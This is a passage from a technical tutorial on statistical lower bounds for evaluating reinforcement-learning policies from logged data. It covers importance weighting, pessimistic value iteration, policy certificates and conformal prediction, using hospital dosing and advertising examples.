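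A high cap leaves the range large, and a low cap discards too much of the return. Analysts can't tune the cap on the same data they use for the bound, because the empirical Bernstein inequality assumes a range fixed in advance. An earlier method by Léon Bottou and colleagues tuned its cutoff on the same data, setting to zero any weight above the fifth-largest in the sample. Thomas therefore classes its guarantee as approximate, and the method also gave looser bounds than his exact method in every grid-world comparison. In his dissertation, Thomas uses a fifth of the data to choose the cap instead of a twentieth.

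Capping is unsafe for an upper bound on harm. If a harmed patient has a weight of 500, a cap of 100 removes four-fifths of that patient's contribution to the harm rate. Thomas solves this by reversing the score before weighting, so that an unharmed patient counts as 1 and a harmed one as 0. A lower bound of 97% on the unharmed share is then an upper bound of 3% on harm.

Reversing the score makes the bound much looser when harm is rare. If none of the 1,000 patients in the single-dose example was harmed, applying the empirical Bernstein bound directly to the weighted harm gives 3.4%. With the score reversed, each patient contributes 4 or ¼ instead of 0, and the variation in the weights alone raises the bound to 16.3%. The direct calculation works here only because no weight can exceed 4. With ten doses and no cap on the weights, it would give an upper bound of about 9,000, which is useless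 because the rate can't exceed 1.

### The mountain-car test

In mountain car, a hill-climbing problem, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories of 20 decisions each from a mediocre policy to evaluate a better one. The estimate was 0.191, and the lower bounds differed mainly because their formulas use different ranges.

| Method | 95% lower bound | Range that enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
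| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 | a cap chosen from separate data (best value about 100) |
| Anderson | 0.055 | largest value in the sample, about 316 |
| Plain empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | largest possible value, over a billion |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | largest possible value, over a billion |

The plain empirical Bernstein bound is called "data-dependent", but one of its terms contains the worst-case range, and that term accounts for almost all of the −129,703. Reducing the term to 0.04 would take roughly 300 billion trajectories. The range is so large because an action can be almost three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, and in the worst case this happens at all 20 steps. None of the 100,000 trajectories came close to that worst case. With a cap of 100, the same term lowers the bound by only about 0.009.

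Anderson's inequality also avoids the worst-case range, because it uses the sample's whole distribution and depends on the largest value observed. But it tends to be loose when the values have no long tail, and it requires all the trajectories to come from one behaviour policy. The capped bound allows several policies, so it suits a hospital that has changed its dosing rule over the years.

### How much data a real application needs

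Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on advertising, using a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. A policy chose between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show that the new policy was better. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

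A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect 2 million trajectories within a couple of weeks, but a hospital that treats 2,000 patients a year would need a thousand years.

A later test in Thomas's dissertation needed much less data. It used another company's website, ten decisions per visitor instead of 20, and a separate weight for each reward. A tenth of the trajectories came from a policy that chose advertisements at random, which gives better data coverage. The new policy's true click rate was 0.496%. With 100,000 trajectories, the lower bound on that rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's 0.432%.

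These tests compare each bound with the true value in the simulator, where visitors' habits don't change over time. In their companion paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the real environment changes.

### Tighter bounds from the t-test and the bootstrap

The capped bound has to hold for every possible distribution of weighted returns, so it is usually too cautious. Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate methods. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution, which becomes reasonable with enough trajectories. The bootstrap estimates the distribution from the data. It resamples the original dataset with replacement 2,000 times, computes the average of each new dataset, and sets the bound near the 5th percentile of those averages, with corrections for bias and skew. Thomas and colleagues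 call an algorithm "safe" if it uses the capped bound and "semi-safe" if it uses either approximation.

To compare error rates, they repeatedly drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and computed 95% lower bounds on its mean. Over 100,000 trials, the capped bound was never wrong. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap stayed close to 5% throughout. The t-test's bound is cautious in small samples because they usually miss the rare large values, which makes their average too low. The same underestimate would cause errors in an upper bound on harm.

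The approximate methods need much less data. On a version of the mountain-car problem, the safe algorithm could improve the policy with 900 trajectories, or 400 with a better search for candidates. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. No version wrongly approved a policy in the grid world or in advertising, and the error rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. But these algorithms look for policies that seem better than the current one, so the low rates may partly reflect how few bad candidates they tested.

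When Thomas tested policies that were worse than the old one, his tightest method had an error rate far above 5% with few trajectories. This method combined the bootstrap with self-normalised weighting, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. The reason for the errors is easiest to see with a single trajectory, where the weight cancels out and leaves only the trajectory's return, which is an estimate of the *old* policy's performance. The estimate moves towards the new policy's performance only as data accumulate.

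Thomas considers this acceptable when the question is whether the new policy beats the old one, because the false bounds still tend to be below the old policy's performance. But they can mislead a hospital with a fixed limit on harm. Suppose 99% of patients are unharmed under the old policy and 95% under the new one, and the hospital requires 97%. A lower bound of 98% for the new policy is below the old policy's 99%, but it would lead the hospital to adopt a policy that breaks its limit.

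### Self-normalised weighting with a finite-sample guarantee

Self-normalised weighting has clear advantages for rare harms. If none of the 1,000 patients was harmed, the estimated unharmed share is exactly 100%, whatever the weights, and the estimate can never leave the range from 0 to 1. The weights also give a rough measure of how much the data are worth, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

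In the single-dose example, the effective sample size is 308, so the 1,000 records are about as informative as 308 patients treated under the new rule. With ten doses chosen in the same way, a million records would be only about as informative as eight patients on average. The effective sample size isn't a guarantee, since it varies from dataset to dataset and doesn't bound the error.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, proved a lower bound that holds at any sample size. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, for any $x\ge 2$, the new policy's performance is at least

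$$B\,(\hat v-\epsilon)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

with any negative quantity replaced by zero. Here $\hat v$ is the self-normalised estimate and $\epsilon$ allows for its random variation. The factor $B$, which is at most 1, corrects for its bias and gets smaller as the policies diverge. The last term allows for the chance that the logged cases were unusually easy. Analysts can compute $\epsilon$ and $B$ by simulating fresh actions from the behaviour policy for the same patients, without knowing anything about how patients respond.

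The theorem covers only one decision per case, requires exact knowledge of the behaviour policy, and assumes that in each case exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. This reward assumption fits a classifier choosing a label, but it fits a hospital choosing doses only if exactly one dose works for each patient. The last term is also large by safety standards. At $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 patients it is 4.3 percentage points, so even a drug that harmed no one would fail a 3% harm limit.

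In a simulation with 10,000 cases and an effective sample size of 655, Kuzborskij and colleagues compared their bound with three other finite-sample bounds. None of the four exceeded the true value in any of 100 repetitions, and theirs was considerably tighter than the others for error rates up to 10%. Empirical likelihood, a method with an asymptotic guarantee, gave bounds much closer to the true value, but for small $\delta$ these bounds exceeded it more often than $\delta$ allows.

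They then used each method to choose among three policies on eight real classification datasets. The policies selected with their bound earned an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on every dataset, while those selected with empirical likelihood earned between 0.21 and 0.71. On two of the datasets, every finite-sample bound was vacuous at $\delta=0.01$, so they raised $\delta$ to 0.05. Raising $\delta$ is reasonable when comparing methods, but a hospital that did so after seeing a vacuous bound would lose its original guarantee.

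### Adding a model of the outcomes

Doubly robust estimators use a model to predict the outcome of each action, then use importance weights to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\hat q(x_i,\pi)+W_i\bigl(R_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat q(x_i,a_i)$ is the predicted return for patient $x_i$ on the dose $a_i$ that the patient received, and $\hat q(x_i,\pi)$ is the average prediction over the doses that the new rule might choose. If the model is good, the weights multiply small errors instead of whole returns, so the estimate varies less. If the model is bad, the correction still removes its bias, provided that the weights are right and the model was trained on other data.

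The weights still multiply over a long horizon, and Jiang and Xie note that doubly robust and self-normalised estimators have much the same exponential data requirement as plain weighting. For a single decision, Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a finite-sample bound by adding $1/\sqrt n$ to every behaviour-policy probability, so that no weight can exceed $\sqrt n$. The more common interval uses the normal approximation, so it is only asymptotically valid.

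Marginalised estimators avoid the product of ratios by using the patient's state. They weight each reward by how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, relative to the old policy. Jiang and Xie illustrate the idea with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the old policy chooses at random. After 20 decisions there are about a million possible action sequences, and a deterministic policy follows only one of them. But every decision occurs in the same state, so a moderate dataset is enough to learn what each action does, and the weight is never more than 2, however long the horizon.

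Marginal weights work only if the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Trajectory weights don't require this, as long as both policies choose actions using only recorded information. Marginal weights also have to be estimated because they depend on how patients respond, whereas analysts can calculate trajectory weights exactly if they know both policies. Steier reports that intervals with finite-sample validity exist for methods of this kind, but only under regularity conditions.

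*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that, when a policy's value is linear in $d$ known features, the number of trajectories needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows as $C_0^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the horizon and $C_0$ measures data coverage. The growth is polynomial in the horizon instead of exponential, but with ten decisions, five features, $C_0=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression still comes to 4 trillion. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but it isn't a certificate, because $C_0$ can't be determined from the logs alone.

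When there are few enough states to list, analysts can also bootstrap from a fitted model. The method in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how states change after each action, simulates many new datasets under the old policy, and evaluates the new policy on each. The spread of the errors in these evaluations gives a confidence interval, whose accuracy depends on how closely the fitted model matches the real environment.

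### Adding synthetic trajectories

If the logs contain few trajectories like those the new policy would produce, a generative model can make more. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such synthetic data can narrow a confidence interval while keeping it valid. One of its methods, DR-PPI, averages the synthetic returns under the new policy, then corrects that average by adding the mean difference between the weighted real returns and synthetic returns from the same starting states. The table gives the widths of 95% intervals in four settings, one of which uses real hospital records of patients who received potassium.

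| Setting | True value | Real data only | Synthetic data simply added | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.5 | 1,930 | 55 (missed) | 1,918 |
| Simulated sepsis | −0.56 | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |
| Simulated running robot | 1,976 | 281.9 | 151.9 (missed) | 281.8 |
| Hospital records | 0.746 | 1.19 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.19 |

Treating synthetic trajectories as real gave narrow intervals that missed the true value every time. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value, but sepsis was the only case where they were clearly narrower than the intervals from real data. A standard doubly robust interval was about $10^{22}$ wide on the hospital records because its outcome model was poor and the weights magnified the errors.

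DR-PPI's guarantee is asymptotic. In repeated tests its intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, but each setting was repeated only 50 times, or 25 for the robot. A method with true coverage of 90% would reach 96% or better in 50 repetitions about one time in nine. Mandyam and colleagues also cap the largest weights, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias. Capping is harmless for a lower bound on a non-negative return, but it can make the upper end of a two-sided interval too low. They recommend using the narrower of the DR-PPI interval and the interval from real data, which can push the error rate above 5%, just as trying several formulas can.

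Their other method, CP-Gen, uses conformal prediction to estimate the new policy's value for patients who start in a particular state. It puts a band around the difference between real and synthetic returns. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but the guaranteed coverage is $1-\alpha$ minus an error term that depends on the unknown true weights. In tests, coverage ranged from 92% to 98% against a target of 95%.

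CP-Gen has a more basic problem with rare harms. The theorem guarantees that the band probably contains the difference for one new pair of trajectories, but the policy's value depends on the *average* difference. Suppose the synthetic patients are never harmed and 1% of real patients are. The difference is zero for 99% of pairs, so a 95% band can contain only zero, and the method would then report a harm rate of exactly 0%.

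All the methods that use importance weights also need the old policy's action probabilities. Hospitals rarely have these, because doctors don't choose doses by sampling from recorded probabilities. Mandyam and colleagues tested the effect of errors in these probabilities in the inventory problem, where the old policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 9.1% each. Coverage began to drop when the estimates were off by one percentage point. That error changes each ratio by about a tenth, and over ten decisions it can change the weight by a factor of three.

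## Lower bounds from pessimistic value estimates

Importance weighting needs the old policy's action probabilities, and the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The hospital can avoid both problems if its patients fall into a limited number of recorded states. Its analysts estimate what each dose does in each state, subtract a margin for error, and combine the results into a lower bound on the value of a whole course of treatment. The same calculation chooses the doses, so it produces both a new policy and a lower bound on its performance. Jin and colleagues call the general method pessimistic value iteration.

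### Working backwards with a penalty

The value of a state is the average total reward from that state to the end of the stay. Suppose a stay has $H$ decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The analysts start with the last decision and work back to the first. For state $s$, action $a$ and step $h$, they find the $n$ logged cases with that combination and compute

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i+\hat V_{h+1}(s'_i)\bigr)-\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

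Here $r_i$ is the reward in case $i$, $s'_i$ is the patient's next state, and $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the value already computed for the next step (zero after the last decision). The penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ grows as $n$ shrinks. The analysts clip each result to between zero and the largest possible remaining reward. A combination with no data gets zero. In each state, the learned policy picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and that value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$.

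For example, a two-day treatment might give a reward of 1 if the patient recovers by the end and 0 otherwise. On day two, 1,000 stable patients received the low dose and 70% recovered, while four received the high dose and all recovered. With Hoeffding penalties and a 5% error rate split over six combinations of state and dose, the lower bound is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for the low dose and 1.00 − 0.77 = 0.23 for the high dose. The learned policy therefore picks the low dose, which gives the stable state a value of 0.65. Suppose a similar calculation gives 0.30 for the critical state. On day one, 500 other patients received the low dose, and 80% of them were stable the next day. The average value of their day-two states is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.58, and a penalty of 0.07 lowers it to 0.51. If the high dose has a smaller lower bound on day one, the policy has a certified recovery rate of at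 least 51%.

Without the penalty, the analysts would have chosen the high dose on the evidence of four patients. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this mistake persists however large the dataset is. Of two actions, one has an average reward of 1 and the other, which appears in only one record, has an average reward of 0. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the action with the higher observed average is wrong at least 7.5% of the time, and about 16% of the time in large datasets. With 1,000 records of the better action, Chen and colleagues' penalty, set for a 5% error rate, reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 1 in 45,000.

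Jin and colleagues call the underlying problem spurious correlation. The same data determine both which action is chosen and the error in its estimated value, so the chosen actions tend to be those whose values are overestimated. Longer treatments make this worse because they offer more combinations that were rarely tried.

### Why the computed value is a lower bound

Suppose every penalty covers its error, meaning that no average in the formula exceeds its true expected value by more than $\Gamma_h(s,a)$. Suppose also that $\hat V_{h+1}$ is already a lower bound on the learned policy's true value at the next step, as it is after the last decision, where both are zero. Then

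$$\hat Q_h(s,a)\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[r+V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}(s')\bigr]=Q^{\hat\pi}_h(s,a),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $V^{\hat\pi}$ is its true value, and $Q^{\hat\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the true value of taking action $a$ now and following $\hat\pi$ afterwards. The first inequality holds because the penalty covers the error, and the second because $\hat V_{h+1}$ is a lower bound. Raising a negative result to zero does no damage, since the true value can't be negative. The inequality holds for every action, including the one that the learned policy takes, so $\hat V_h$ is a lower bound too. Repeating the argument leads back to the first decision. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for problems with no fixed last step, where later rewards count for less.

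If all patients start in the same state, $\hat V_1$ for that state is an a posteriori lower bound on the learned policy's performance. If they start in different states, the analysts also have to allow for error in the estimated mix of starting states.

This certificate remains valid even though the data determined the policy. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that most methods for evaluating a policy from logs offer little or no guarantee when the policy comes from the same batch of data. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this problem because its penalties cover every combination of state and action at once. With 25 states, two doses and ten steps, there are $2^{250}$ possible policies, but the analysts only have to divide the error rate among 500 combinations of state, dose and step.

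The main assumption, which Jin and colleagues call compliance, is that given the recorded state and the action, the reward and next state follow the same probabilities as in the real environment, whatever happened in earlier cases. Doctors may choose doses in any way that depends only on the records, and may change their habits as results come in. If their habits change, the number of cases can depend on the outcomes, and the simple formulas for a fixed sample size no longer apply. Compliance fails if doctors give the high dose to patients who look sicker than their records suggest.

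Under compliance, a lack of data lowers the certificate but does not make it false. An untried dose gets a value of zero, so choosing it cannot raise the learned policy's estimated value. For an upper bound on harm, analysts must add the penalty instead of subtracting it and assume that an untried dose will cause the greatest possible harm.

### How large the penalties are

Whether this bound is useful depends on the total penalty. Suppose there are ten steps with 50 state-dose combinations each, and each of the 500 combinations gets an error rate of 0.01%. The value can range from 0 to 10, but outcomes one step ahead are fairly predictable, so $r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ has a sample variance of 0.25. The table gives the total Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein penalties, and the resulting certificates for a policy whose logged rewards average 0.8 per step, or 8 in total.

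| | 500 cases per combination | 5,000 cases per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Total Hoeffding penalty | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Total Bernstein penalty | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Certificate with Hoeffding | 0 | 5.0 |
| Certificate with Bernstein | 2.4 | 7.2 |

If the old rule earns 7, the hospital can replace it only when the certificate uses the Bernstein penalty and 5,000 cases per combination. With 500 cases per combination, the Hoeffding certificate is vacuous.

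At 500 cases, the range of possible values contributes 4.6 of the 5.6 Bernstein penalty, and the variance contributes 1.0. The two terms become equal at about 10,800 cases per combination. The analysts can reduce the range term by using the largest reward still available at each step, which is 10 at the first decision and 1 at the last. With 500 cases, this cuts the total penalties to 5.3 for Hoeffding and 3.5 for Bernstein.

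These figures assume that each step has its own fold, a separate batch of trajectories, because $\hat V_{h+1}$ is also estimated from data. If the same patients determine both $\hat V_{h+1}$ and the average that uses it, the terms in that average are no longer independent, and the usual inequalities don't apply. Ten folds with 500 cases in each of 50 combinations require at least 250,000 trajectories, even if the old rule spreads patients evenly across them, and a hospital with 2,000 patients a year would need 125 years to collect that many.

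It is even harder to certify that harm is rare. Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing treatment unharmed, so that values lie between 0 and 1, and the logs contain no harm. The Bernstein penalty still totals 46 percentage points with 500 cases per combination and 4.6 points with 5,000. To certify a harm rate below 3%, the hospital would need about 7,700 cases per combination, or almost 3.9 million trajectories. A trial of the new rule could certify the same limit with 99 patients if none were harmed. Part of the difference arises because the penalties are added as if the error at every step were as unfavourable as possible, whereas the trial measures the final outcome directly.

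### Reusing the data

Splitting the data ten ways is wasteful. One way to avoid it is to bound the error in the whole distribution of next states, which covers every possible $\hat V_{h+1}$ at once. Dann and colleagues explain that this widens the penalty by a factor of about $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of states. With 25 states, that factor is about 5, which is worse than the factor of about 3.2 by which splitting the data ten ways widens a $1/\sqrt n$ penalty.

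Chen and colleagues reuse all the data at every step. For each state, they compare the real calculation with an artificial one that leaves out that state's recorded transitions. The two give nearly the same values, so an inequality for independent data still applies with slightly larger margins. This argument shows that the amount of data required grows at the best possible rate, but the constants are large. The coefficients in their lemma are 8 and 26, compared with 2 and 7/3 in Maurer and Pontil's corresponding inequality. With 500 cases in each of 50 combinations, a maximum value of 10 and a 5% error rate, the range term alone is about 8.7 at a single step.

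*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) uses a Bernstein penalty with coefficients 2 and 14. In the ten-step example, the penalty totals 27 with 500 cases per combination and 3.0 with 5,000, which is no better than the Hoeffding penalty. Large constants don't affect proofs about growth rates, but they can make the bound too loose for a hospital with a fixed dataset, so the hospital should calculate the penalty before choosing a method.

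### Bounds on the distance from the best policy

Most theorems about pessimistic value iteration bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. After the penalty, the best action's score is at most $2\Gamma$ below its true value. The chosen action scores at least as high, and its score is a lower bound on its true value. So a single choice loses at most $2\Gamma$, with $\Gamma$ evaluated at the best action, however poor the data on the others. Over a whole treatment, these bounds add up along the best policy's path.

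Yin and Wang turn that sum into the full version of the bound that Yin and colleagues review. They replace the number of cases by its expected value, and the estimated next-step value by the best policy's true value $V^*$. If the logs include every state and action that some best policy visits, and the dataset is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$v^*-v^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;C'\sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSA/\delta)}{n}}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{(s,a)}d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_h+V^*_{h+1})}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}}\;+\;\rho.$$

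Here $v^*$ and $v^{\hat\pi}$ are the performance of the best policy and the learned policy, $A$ is the number of actions, and $n$ is now the number of trajectories. The remainder $\rho$ is proportional to $H^3/(n\,\bar d_m)$, apart from constants and logarithms, where $\bar d_m$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the old policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. Yin and Wang call the main term the intrinsic bound.

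A simpler bound summarises data coverage in one number, the single-policy concentrability coefficient. It is the smallest $C^*$ for which

$$d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\;\le\;C^*\,d_h^{\mu}(s,a)\quad\text{for every step, state and action.}$$

If the best policy would put 80% of patients in some combination of state and dose, and the old policy put 20% there, $C^*$ is at least 4. A value near 1 means that the old policy already behaved much like the best one. Chen and colleagues give results for VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), which is pessimistic value iteration on a finite list of states. A version of it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, with high probability, once the number of trajectories exceeds

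$$\frac{c\,H^3SC^*\ln(KH/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of trajectories itself and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Apart from logarithms, no method can do better on the hardest problems. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C^*$, but anyone who wants to evaluate the guarantee does.

| Quantity | Can the hospital obtain it from the logs? |
|---|---|
| $n$, $H$, $S$, $A$, $\delta$ | Yes |
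| Old policy's visit frequencies $d^\mu$ | Approximately, from counts |
| Smallest frequency $\bar d_m$ | No, since a very rare combination may not appear |
| Best policy $\pi^*$, its visit frequencies and its value $V^*$ | No, since they depend on the unknown environment |
| Variance of $r_h+V^*_{h+1}$ | No, since it depends on $V^*$ |
| $C^*$ | No, since it depends on $\pi^*$ |
| $C'$, $c$ and the constants inside $\rho$ | No, since the theorems leave them unspecified |

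Even with all these numbers, the hospital wouldn't have a safety certificate, because a policy can be close to the best available and still harm too many patients if every available policy does.

The bounds are more useful for choosing a method and planning data collection. In Yin and Wang's comparison, the number of trajectories needed grows with the horizon $H$ as $H^5$ for the original version of VI-LCB, $H^4$ for their own analysis of a Hoeffding-style penalty, and $H^3$ for a Bernstein penalty. With ten decisions, each additional power of $H$ means ten times as much data. Their formula can also show which combinations of state and dose contribute most to the sum. Collecting a hundred times as many cases of one combination would cut its contribution by a factor of ten. If only two of the ten steps involve chance, only those two contribute to the main term.

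Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound for each individual problem, to show that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than their algorithm. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{H/\bar d_m}$, which is about 22 in the ten-step example with evenly spread data, so they match less closely than the word "intrinsic" suggests. Yin and Wang attribute the gap to a technical limitation of the proof.

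These guarantees also cover logs that miss part of what the best policy does, but the bound then has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. If the best policy gives 30% of patients a dose that isn't in the logs at the first of ten steps, that term is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Pessimistic value iteration might never find the better treatment, but its lower bound on the value of the policy it chooses is still valid.

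All these results concern average performance, which can be high despite a small number of severe injuries. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends pessimistic value iteration to other measures of risk, including conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes. Focusing on the worst 5% of outcomes can magnify estimation errors up to 20-fold. The paper's guarantees again compare the learned policy with the best one.

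### Policy certificates

Dann and colleagues designed policy certificates for online learning, where an algorithm keeps collecting data while it treats patients. Before each episode, the algorithm reports an interval for the expected return of its current policy and an upper bound on how far that policy falls short of the best one. A doctor can step in if either is unacceptable.

The algorithm works backwards through the steps twice, once adding a margin at each step to get an upper bound on the best possible value, and once subtracting a margin to get a lower bound on the current policy's value. The current policy's true value lies between these bounds, so it is below the best possible value by at most the difference between them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the certificates are correct, however many episodes there are.

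In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of cases after 2 million episodes. The policy's shortfall and the certificates both jumped, and their correlation over all 4 million episodes was 0.94. That makes the certificates a good warning of a larger shortfall, but a high correlation doesn't mean they are tight, since a certificate that is always ten times the true shortfall would have a correlation of 1. The algorithm could observe the features whose distribution changed, and the experiment doesn't test a change in how patients with the same recorded features respond.

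With fixed data, the two-sided calculation still works, but the guarantee that certificates improve no longer applies. The online algorithm chooses the action with the highest *upper* bound. If that action turns out badly, the new data lower its upper bound, so wide certificates eventually become rare. Fixed logs provide no new data, so the same rule would keep favouring untested doses. The hospital should therefore choose the policy with the highest lower bound.

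The upper bound is still useful because subtracting the lower bound from it gives the hospital a computable limit on the learned policy's shortfall. But this limit requires much better data coverage than a performance certificate does. Suppose the learned policy uses only the low dose, which has thousands of records, and no patient has ever received the high dose. The hospital can certify how the low dose performs, but not that it is close to the best option, since the high dose might cure everyone.

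One advantage of a fixed dataset is that it allows narrower margins than online certificates need, since those have to hold after every episode. A hospital that analyses its logs once, for example, needs only a single valid bound.

### When the states can't be listed

Real patient records contain continuous measurements, so few patients are in exactly the same state. The analysts could group them, but the method then requires patients in the same group to respond alike. They could instead describe each state and action by $d$ numbers, called features, and fit a model that applies what it learns from one patient to others with similar features.

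In a linear Markov decision process, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$. Jin and colleagues estimate the next-step value by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small charge for large coefficients. Their penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(s_i,a_i)\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

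where the sum runs over the $K$ logged cases at step $h$. If each feature simply marks one combination of state and action, the square root equals $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for a combination with $n$ cases, much as in the finite problem. With more general features, the penalty can be small for a patient unlike any in the logs, as long as the patient's features are a modest combination of features that the logs cover well.

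The theorem sets $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\delta)}$ but doesn't give the constant $c$, so the hospital can't compute a certificate from it directly. Even with $c=1$, a typical penalty over the logged cases is about 3 per step with five features, ten steps and 25,000 cases. The total is then about 30, but the return can't exceed 10. Jin and colleagues note that splitting the data can reduce the dependence on $d$.

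For more general models, theorems usually assume realizability and Bellman completeness. Realizability means that the model class contains the true value function of the best policy. Completeness means that, for any next-step value function the method might produce, the class also contains the function that gives the true expected reward plus next-step value. A linear Markov decision process satisfies both. For other differentiable models, such as smooth neural networks, Yin and colleagues also require the logs to be varied enough to determine the model's parameters. They measure this variety by a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution.

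Realizability alone isn't enough, because at each step the method fits the expected reward plus $\hat V_{h+1}$, which differs from the true value function by the penalties and errors from later steps. A larger model class is more likely to satisfy realizability but can break completeness, since each added function creates a new target that the class has to contain.

When completeness fails, the "lower bound" can exceed the true value. Suppose that a severity score $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true expected value at some step is $x^2$, but the analysts fit a straight line. With unlimited data, the best fit is $x-\tfrac16$, which gives 0.333 for a patient with a score of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. With little data, a large penalty covers this error of 0.083. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks towards zero but the error stays, so the certificate becomes tighter but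 also more likely to be false.

### Testing the model on held-out data

Steier recommends fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman residuals grow with the horizon. The residual for each held-out case is the difference between the fitted value and the sum of the observed reward and the next state's fitted value. If the residuals grow, the linear model is wrong. A hospital can rarely collect data from a random policy, but it can calculate residuals on held-out logs.

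The test can reveal a bad model, but passing it doesn't prove completeness. Each residual combines the model's error with random variation in how patients respond. In the severity example, if the random variation has a variance of 0.25, the average squared residual is about 0.256. The model's error accounts for only 0.006 of that, and the analysts see only the total. The plain average of the residuals doesn't help either, because the line is too high in the middle and too low at the ends, and these errors cancel to zero over all patients.

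Averages within groups are more informative. Of 2,000 held-out patients, about 400 have scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and their average residual would differ from zero by about 0.08, with a standard error of 0.025. Analysts would probably notice the problem if they checked this group, but a record with dozens of measurements has far too many possible groups to check them all.

Completeness, which Steier describes as "rarely checkable in practice", also covers every next-step function the method could produce, whereas the test checks only the ones it did produce. This matters less for a single certificate, which depends only on the functions used to compute it. A more serious limitation is that held-out logs cover the same patients and doses as the rest of the logs. If the new policy often gives high doses to patients over 70 and the old one almost never did, the residuals contain little information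 about the cases that matter most. The linear penalty may still be small there because it assumes the same straight line continues.

The 5% error rate therefore applies only if the model assumptions hold. The analysts could add an allowance for model error to every penalty, but they would have to assume its size. Yin and colleagues recommend learning a policy first, then evaluating it separately. If the hospital has reserved some logs and knows the old policy's action probabilities, it can use the value model only to choose the policy, then certify that policy on the reserved logs with the capped importance-weighted bound. A wrong value model may then lead to a poor policy, but it can't invalidate the certificate.

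## Conformal guarantees for the calibration set in hand

A certificate built on a value model can be false if the model is wrong. Conformal prediction avoids this problem because it makes no assumptions about the model and measures the model's errors on held-out patients. Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts the peak level of the drug in a patient's blood. A dose that looks safe can be dangerous if the true level is far above the prediction, so the doctors want a range around each prediction.

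### The algorithm and its average guarantee

In split conformal prediction, a new patient's set contains every answer whose score is at or below a threshold $\hat q$. The score can be any measure of how badly an answer fits the model's prediction (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*). Here it is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual drug level. With $n$ calibration patients and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of their scores, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

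With 1,000 calibration patients and a 90% target, $k$ is 901. If the 901st smallest error is 1.9 milligrams per litre, every new patient's range is the predicted level plus or minus 1.9.

Leaving ties aside, an exchangeable new patient's score is again equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so

$$\Pr(\text{range contains the true level})=\frac{k}{n+1},$$

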